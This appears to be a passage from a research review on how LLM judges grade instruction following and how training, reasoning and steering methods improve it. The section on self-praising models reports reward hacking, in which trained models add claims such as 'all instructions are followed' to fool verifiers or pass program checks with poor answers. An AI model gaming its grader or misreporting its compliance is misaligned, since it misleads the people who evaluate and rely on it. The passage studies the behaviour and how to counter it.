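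The scores are less reassuring about Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge, and the paper reports no such check for it. Opus gave the 11 models from other companies an average of 4.8 points more than the other two judges did. It gave itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8 points more and Claude Sonnet 4.5 6.6 points more, the three largest differences. Opus, which also wrote the questions, may prefer replies like its own, or the Claude models may interpret the questions as it does. The evidence is weak, because when Opus's scores are compared with GPT-5.5's alone, the gap is almost as large for Gemma 4 12B as for the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 still ranks first under all three judges.

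### Items on which judges disagree

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on disputed checklist items. They collected real replies to prompts from benchmarks such as SysBench, StructFlowBench and AdvancedIF, and had four judge models grade each reply against its full checklist. They discarded every item on which all four agreed. The judges then graded the remaining items one at a time, and the 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models read the judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 items on which the two models agreed became the hard set.

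The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied items and on failed ones, so guessing gives about 50%.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |

GPT-4o, the original judge for SysBench and StructFlowBench, was barely better than guessing on the hard set and scored 49.5% on the hard items that involve system prompts. Its agreement with people on SysBench was still above 94% because most items there are not disputed. GPT-4o's verdicts are therefore least reliable on borderline replies, which are often the ones that separate good models.

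The labels in the hard set are also imperfect. Two people checked 160 labels from both sets and agreed with 85.0% of them. A judge that scores above 80% may therefore be close to the highest score the labels allow.

Pan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they graded one item at a time and explained their reasoning. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that grading items in batches saves money but affects accuracy. In AdvancedIF and ComplexIF, the judge answers a task's questions together, so some of its errors may be avoidable. However, Wen and colleagues also grade whole checklists at once, citing earlier evidence that this works better for reasoning models, so the best method may depend on the judge.

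### IF-RewardBench and its preference graphs

Most tests of judge models measure whether they grade one reply correctly or choose the better of two. Wen and colleagues, mainly at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, published IF-RewardBench in March 2026 to test whether judges can rank several replies to the same prompt. It has 842 instructions: 393 single requests, 202 multi-turn conversations and 247 conversations with system prompts. Some come from real applications and others from benchmarks such as Multi-IF, SysBench and IHEval.

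One of 16 models wrote all eight replies to each instruction, which keeps differences in writing style from affecting the ranking. Programs graded the constraints that had an existing check, and 22 trained annotators graded the rest, with two people judging each reply independently. They agreed on 92% of their first verdicts (kappa 0.67). This is only slightly higher than the agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on ComplexIF, although the items were different. After discussion and another round of checking, agreement with the final labels reached 95% (kappa 0.87).

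The researchers then turned these labels into a preference graph, which records which replies are better than which. Let $j_{uk}$ be 1 if reply $u$ satisfies constraint $k$ and 0 otherwise. Reply $v$ is better than reply $u$ only if

$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \ \text{for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad j_{vk} > j_{uk} \ \text{for at least one } k$$

The better reply meets every requirement the other one meets, plus at least one more. Four possible replies to the playlist request illustrate this.

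| Reply | Under 100 words | 10 to 15 songs | No Beatles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | No |

A is better than the others, and both B and C are better than D. The graph has no link between B and C, so nobody has to decide whether including a Beatles song is a worse fault than being too long. Two annotators reviewed every link and kept only the 71.2% that both considered correct and unambiguous. The finished benchmark has 6,011 replies and 9,145 links.

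The score for a judge is Kendall's tau, which compares the judge's ranking with the links in the graph. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of linked pairs that the judge puts in the right order and $D$ is the number it puts in the wrong order. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score means that the judge usually prefers the worse reply. The published version of the measure also adjusts for ties.

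When judge models graded each reply against a checklist, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 0.609. A separate group of people scored 0.755 on the same task. Without ties, these two scores would mean ordering about 80% and 88% of pairs correctly. GPT-5.1 scored 0.525, and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.6, scored 0.422.

Both judge models and people were worse at identifying failed constraints than satisfied ones. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 was 0.909 for satisfied constraints and 0.681 for failed ones, while the human scores were 0.923 and 0.744. Judge models did relatively well on numbers and formatting, but fell furthest behind people on style and on constraints that set up a situation or persona.

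Judges were also less accurate when stronger models wrote the replies, probably because those replies were better and more alike. Grading may therefore get harder as chat models improve. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's score slightly, from 0.422 to 0.484, but seven or nine verdicts brought no further gain. Turning off its reasoning lowered the score to 0.284.

### Judging without a checklist

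Wen and colleagues also had judge models compare pairs of replies without a checklist, then combined the results into a ranking. The judge models had to identify which constraints applied themselves.

| Judge | Single requests: with checklist, without | Multi-turn: with, without | System prompt: with, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.561, 0.589 | 0.599, 0.460 | 0.555, 0.489 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.523, 0.521 | 0.510, 0.438 | 0.523, 0.410 |
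| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.359, 0.397 | 0.412, 0.257 | 0.415, 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429, 0.359 | 0.428, 0.263 | 0.409, 0.189 |

Without the checklist, most of these judges did about as well on single requests, and two did slightly better, but all four did clearly worse on multi-turn conversations and system prompts. The checklist seems to help mainly because someone has already decided which instructions are in force, as is also the case with a MultiChallenge question. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the judges scored replies separately in one case and in pairs in the other.

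Much of the judges' trouble with system prompts came from conflicts between the system prompt and the user. About a fifth of IF-RewardBench's system-prompt instructions come from IHEval, where such conflicts are common. On the IHEval instructions, GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 without a checklist and DeepSeek V3.2 scored −0.474, so both usually preferred the reply that broke the system prompt. Of the 16 judges listed, only Gemini 3 Flash (0.161) and GPT-5 mini (0.211) scored above zero.

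In one example, the system prompt requires three bullet points marked with asterisks, and the user asks for five marked with hyphens. Gemini 3 Flash identified the conflict but chose the reply that followed the user, on the grounds that this reply was more useful for the current task. In another case, GLM-4.6 wrote that following the user's latest and most specific instruction is usually better. Both judges applied the reverse of the benchmark's priority order.

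Removing the IHEval conflicts from the averages almost closes the gap between system prompts and single requests for some judges. Without them, GLM-4.6 scores about 0.38 on system-prompt instructions, compared with 0.36 on single requests, and DeepSeek V3.2 scores about 0.38, compared with 0.40. System prompts therefore don't seem especially hard to judge unless they conflict with the user. These conflicts don't explain the lower scores on multi-turn conversations, where the most likely cause is the difficulty of finding the constraints that still apply.

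### Rankings, levels and single verdicts

Ranking models is the safest use of a judge's scores, provided that the same judge grades every model and the gaps are large. Switching judges can reverse a small gap. On ComplexIF, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.6 points when GPT-5.5 is the judge but trails it by 0.8 when Claude Opus 4.6 is. A ranking can also be badly wrong if the judge's errors favor one kind of model. For example, on a benchmark of conflicts between system prompts and user requests, a judge that gives higher scores to replies that follow the user would put the models that best respect system prompts at the bottom.

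An absolute score means little unless the judge is named. Mercor's top AdvancedIF score of 86.7% is almost nine points above GPT-5's original average, but changing the judge moved some ComplexIF scores by nearly that much, so the gap shows clear progress only if the same judge produced both scores. A developer who needs to know how often an assistant will break a rule can get a better estimate by having people grade a sample of replies and using their grades to correct the judge's figure.

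Single verdicts are the least reliable. Even the two ComplexIF judges with the highest agreement differed on about one in 18 judged items. Each task has five or six such items, so if the disagreements were independent, the two judges would differ on at least one item in about a quarter of tasks. This unreliability matters most when developers use the verdicts to train a model, since the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

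Disagreement between judge models can show which verdicts a person should check. In a trial by Pan and colleagues on 506 difficult items with human labels, the verdict was correct 96.6% of the time when four judges agreed. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time.

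## What makes models keep more of their instructions

The quickest remedy needs no training. Developers can usually turn on a model's reasoning or ask for more of it.

### Reasoning before the reply

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, using three open-weight models whose reasoning they could control.

| Model | Tasks passed with least reasoning | Tasks passed with most reasoning | Average output in tokens |
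|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16.0% (off) | 28.0% (on) | About 700, rising to 5,300–6,100 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.3% (off) | 37.6% (on) | About 700, rising to 5,300–6,100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.7% (low) | 23.1% (high) | 767, rising to 4,088 |

Reasoning made more difference than model size. With reasoning off, the 27B version of Qwen3.5 scored only about 7 points higher than the 4B version. With reasoning on for both models, the 27B version passed more tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 31.5%.

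Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan its reply around the constraints and check them before answering. If so, reasoning should help most when one text must satisfy many rules. On AdvancedIF, He and colleagues tested four closed models with full reasoning and again with little or none. Full reasoning raised scores by an average of about 7 points for single requests, 5 for carry-over conversations and 3 for system prompts. GPT-5 did no better on system prompts with full reasoning (72.8%) than with low effort (73.1%). The sample is small, but reasoning seems to help more with combining rules than with keeping them across turns.

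Reasoning makes the output much longer, about eight times as long for the Qwen models, which makes replies slower and more expensive. When Qwen3.5 9B always chose the most likely next token while reasoning, it fell into repetitive loops and used up its entire output allowance on 907 of the 1,245 tasks. With the recommended settings, which include a penalty for repetition, the share of tasks that reached the output limit fell from 73% to 2%.

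### Training on rubrics

He and colleagues, mostly at Meta, also developed a training method called RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, receives a score for each one (the reward), and becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The reward comes from rubrics, but human experts can't write one for every training prompt or grade every reply. RIFL trains models to do both jobs:

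1. **Write the rubrics.** The researchers trained a copy of Llama 4 Maverick on 20,000 to 30,000 prompts with expert-written rubrics. It then wrote rubrics for about 10,000 new prompts. Its agreement with expert rubrics, measured by F1, rose from 0.639 to 0.790.
2. **Grade the replies.** A second copy, the verifier, learned from about 5,000 examples in which experts explained their verdict on each item. It then practiced on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'.
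3. **Train the chat model.** A third copy wrote replies to the new prompts. Each reply earned 1 if the verifier passed every rubric item and 0 otherwise.

The reward is therefore the pass formula again, with a generated rubric and a trained judge. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the third step maximizes

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j(x, r)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

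The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's replies become less like the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

Training hardly changed the verifier's accuracy on individual items, but it raised the F1 for failed items from 0.506 to 0.591, still below o3-mini's.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | After RIFL |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single requests | 60.7% | 66.4% |
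| AdvancedIF, carry-over | 51.0% | 56.4% |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 42.4% | 51.5% |
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4% | 58.1% |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4% | 40.3% |
| IFEval | 89.9% | 90.0% |

For AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, o3-mini replaced the trained verifier as the grader, so the gains can't be due just to the verifier's mistakes. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat quality, also rose, from 84.8% to 88.8% on the older version and from 30.9% to 31.7% on the newer one. But all these results come from single training runs, and the MultiChallenge gain is only about eight of 273 conversations, which could easily be chance.

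### Full marks or partial credit

He and colleagues compared the all-or-nothing reward with a fractional one, equal to the share of rubric items satisfied, and with a hybrid that averages the two.

| Reward | Single requests | Carry-over | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Fractional | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
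| Hybrid | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% (printed as 55.7%) |

The all-or-nothing reward did best overall. The researchers suggest that it pushes the model to meet every requirement, as the benchmark demands, and that partial credit exposes training to more of the verifier's errors. They rank the hybrid reward second, but its three scores average 52.8%, which would put it last.

The fractional reward did best on carry-over conversations, by 8 points. It also left the model 11 points worse at single requests than before training, and it is hard to see why partial credit would do both. Single requests score higher than carry-over conversations in all the paper's other AdvancedIF results, so the fractional reward's scores for the two may be swapped. If so, the all-or-nothing reward is best in every group. Either way, one training run is too little evidence for choosing a fractional reward to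 improve carry-over.

Each kind of reward has a known weakness, as *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) also notes. A fractional reward, like the constraint-level pass rate, can be high for a reply that breaks the one hard rule. An all-or-nothing reward may give the model nothing to learn from, because many training methods compare several replies to the same prompt, and if none passes, all score the same. For example, if a model satisfies each of ten items 80% of the time, independently, only about 11% of its replies pass, and there is about a 40% chance that all eight replies in a group fail.

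### Models that praise their own replies

In early RIFL experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the verifier into giving higher scores. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

In one example, a teacher asked for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model added a note under most of the jokes explaining which requirements the joke met, announced a revision, and then repeated the whole set several times. The teacher would have to delete most of the reply before using it.

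He et al. responded by adding two requirements to every training rubric: the reply must be clean, without long self-evaluation, and complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Because the reward is all-or-nothing, a reply that praises itself now gets no reward if the verifier detects the praise. Training the verifier on expert verdicts also helped.

The researchers report that the two extra items fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with sample replies rather than counts. One sample meant to show the trained verifier's benefit is an invitation to a dragon-themed party. It contains no self-praise, but it has ten exclamation marks, although the user allowed only five.

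*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that after training with a reward from a judge called Rubric-ARM-8B, a model ended 133 of its 541 IFEval replies with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before training. Of these endings, 56 included an explicit claim of compliance, up from 1. The model's average IFEval score fell from 77.0% to 73.8%, while its Arena-Hard score rose by 9.1 points. Correcting for style reduced that gain to 2.5 points, so most of it came from style. A developer who looked only at general quality scores could have concluded that the model had improved, even though it followed instructions less well.

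To fix this, the paper gives the judge tools. A program counts the words, so nothing the reply claims can change the count. With this method, at most 23 replies ended in a summary or self-assessment, and at most 2 claimed compliance.

A stricter grading prompt can also expose the problem. *OPD Before RL* (2026) studied a model that increasingly claimed to satisfy its rubric even when the requested explanation was missing. When the judge had to ignore such claims and quote the text that earned each mark, the rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. By step 600 of training, all eight replies got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer distinguish good replies from bad ones on those prompts.

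A reply can't pass a program's check just by claiming to comply, but it can pass while barely answering the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows that frontier models can get full credit for such replies. Publicly released models that had trained on program-checked rewards satisfied more constraints but wrote poorer replies. To correct this, the paper proposes CALIF, which adds a bonus for replies to which an unchanged copy of the model assigns high probability given the request alone. A playlist of invented titles, for example, might satisfy every constraint but earn little of this bonus.

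In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a rubric judge to train an Amazon model to follow instructions and saw no serious reward hacking at that stage. They argue that instruction following is close to what the model already does, which leaves little room to game the judge. RIFL's early experiments show that instruction-following training doesn't always leave so little room.

### Training on conflicts

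Rubric training rewards a model for following instructions, but the model also needs to learn which to follow when they conflict. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals (what to do) and constraints (limits on how to do it). In "Summarize this paper in exactly 3 bullets", the summary is the goal and the number of bullets is the constraint. They found that two existing training sets, from OpenAI and NVIDIA, contain conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

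To fill the gap, they wrote 99 text-processing instructions and built each example by putting one in the system prompt and another in the user's message. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to wrap the user's message in XML tags, and the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct reply wraps the user's instruction in tags without carrying it out. Pairing the instructions in both orders and removing unusable cases left 9,544 examples. Programs produced the correct and incorrect replies, so the training data didn't need human labels or a judge's verdicts.

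The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the correct reply $y^+$ more likely relative to the incorrect reply $y^-$. It minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y^+) - g(y^-)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $g(y)$ measures how much training has raised the probability of reply $y$.

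The researchers tested the result on four benchmarks, including IHEval and IH-Benchmark, by dividing each model's score under conflict by its score without conflict. For instance, GPT-4o's older IHEval scores of 70.0 with conflict and 91.9 without would give 76%.

| Model | Change in this ratio | Change in average score without conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | +34.3 points | +1.7 points |
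| Gemma 4 12B | +19.4 points | −1.1 points |

The last column averages eight tests, including mathematics and general knowledge. Adding the new examples to part of NVIDIA's training set raised the ratio by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma, compared with training on that part alone.

Qwen may have needed practice at text processing as well as at prioritizing instructions. Before training, it produced the correct reply in only 19.8% of the new examples. When its answer matched neither instruction, it had usually chosen the right task but done it badly. But better text processing can't easily explain the gains on the other benchmarks, whose tasks are very different.

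The ratio rose above 100% in a small share of cases, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues conclude that training should also include ordinary requests without conflicts. A model that saw only conflicts might learn to treat every user message as text to process.

### Changing the influence of a message

Other methods leave the trained model as it is and intervene while it generates a reply. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, edit the information that the model stores about the prompt. Each of the model's attention heads, units that gather information from earlier text, adds up stored values $v_t$ weighted by attention $\alpha_t$. Their method, V-Steer, inserts a multiplier:

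$$\sum_t \alpha_t v_t \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_t \alpha_t\, m_t\, v_t$$

By default, $m_t$ is 3.5 for the system prompt's rule, 0.25 for the user's conflicting instruction and 1 for everything else. V-Steer changes only the heads where the user's instruction contributes more than the system prompt's rule to the first token of the reply.

On IHEval's formatting conflicts, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 14.5% to 77.1% with one turn and from 20.1% to 64.5% with two. It barely slowed the model, and scores without conflicts fell by only 2 points on average.

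V-Steer requires someone to mark the conflicting text. The trained methods in the paper's comparison don't get this help, so the comparison favors V-Steer. A simpler version needs no marking because it boosts the whole system prompt and suppresses the whole user message, but that includes the question the model has to answer. It lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Weaker suppression reduced that loss to about 2 points, but it also lowered compliance with the system prompt on a separate test from 82.9% to 60.6%.

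Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, avoid the need to mark text. For each token of the reply, their method compares the model's predictions with and without each role's messages. The influence of role $R$ is the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

$$I(R) = \mathrm{JSD}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x \setminus R)\big)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two are identical. If the user has more influence than the system prompt, IHDec adjusts the score of every possible next token in the direction of

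$$\Delta = \log \frac{P(\cdot \mid x \setminus \text{user})}{P(\cdot \mid x \setminus \text{system})}$$

Suppose the system prompt requires capital letters and the user asks for lower case. The model is more likely to write "THE" when the user's message is hidden and "the" when the system prompt is hidden, so the adjustment favors "THE". The adjustment weakens as the reply goes on, because keeping it constant made replies drift off topic.

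| Model | Multi-turn, no conflict | Multi-turn, conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with IHDec | 68.4% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.6% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 8B with IHDec | 83.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 8B trained with VerIH | 86.3% | 51.7% |

In multi-turn conflicts, IHDec beat one training-based method on Llama, but on Qwen3 8B it scored about 10 points below VerIH, which trains the model to reason about conflicts. Adding IHDec to VerIH brought no multi-turn gain. These results only partly support the abstract's claim that IHDec outperforms training-based methods in such conflicts.

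IHDec roughly doubles the time it takes to generate a reply. Llama's general conversation score barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.21 out of 10, but Qwen3 8B lost 7.6 points on single-turn formatting tasks without conflicting instructions. One likely reason is that IHDec often intervenes when nothing is wrong. Its trigger activated on 77.7% of multi-turn prompts without conflicts. A user's question naturally shapes a reply more than the system prompt does, so its greater influence is poor evidence that the model is disobeying the system prompt.

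Both methods need access to the model's internal calculations, so a developer who uses a closed model through an ordinary interface can't apply them. That developer has to rely on reasoning settings and the wording of the system prompt.

### Gains outside the training data

Training on conflicting instructions has the best evidence of carrying over to new tasks. Chen and colleagues trained on pairs of English text-processing instructions, and their models improved on tests involving application rules, tool results and conflicts in six languages. However, all of these tests involve conflicts, and the paper doesn't report multi-turn scores separately.

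Correcting the balance between roles may also help a model follow a user's earlier rules, though the evidence from IHDec is limited. In one test, users ask the model to keep their exam scores secret and later request a report that would naturally include them. IHDec raised Llama's accuracy on this test from 80.1% to 86.3%, even though both instructions come from the user.

The evidence for rubric training is mixed. RIFL's gain on MultiChallenge was small and uncertain, but Chang and colleagues report that their instruction-following stage raised MultiChallenge scores from 31.1% to 55.8% and IFBench scores from 63.8% to 77.8%. They designed that stage partly to improve retention across turns and chose MultiChallenge to measure it, so the result mainly shows that targeted training works. More surprisingly, the MultiChallenge score rose another 10 points, to 65.8%, after later stages that trained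 tool use and general reply quality.

Training on single requests can help with other single requests. In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on AdvancedIF's single requests, using a judge that cost about $12 to run. Scores improved or stayed level on eight of IFEval's nine instruction types, but IFEval's prompts are also single requests. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks after rubric training on business tasks, but those benchmarks test tool use.

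None of these results shows whether a model trained to keep following earlier instructions still stops following the ones a user withdraws. AdvancedIF's tasks with a change of subject come closest to testing this, but RIFL's carry-over score averages them with the rest. A model could improve on that average and still refuse to suggest Beatles songs after the user has said they are allowed again.
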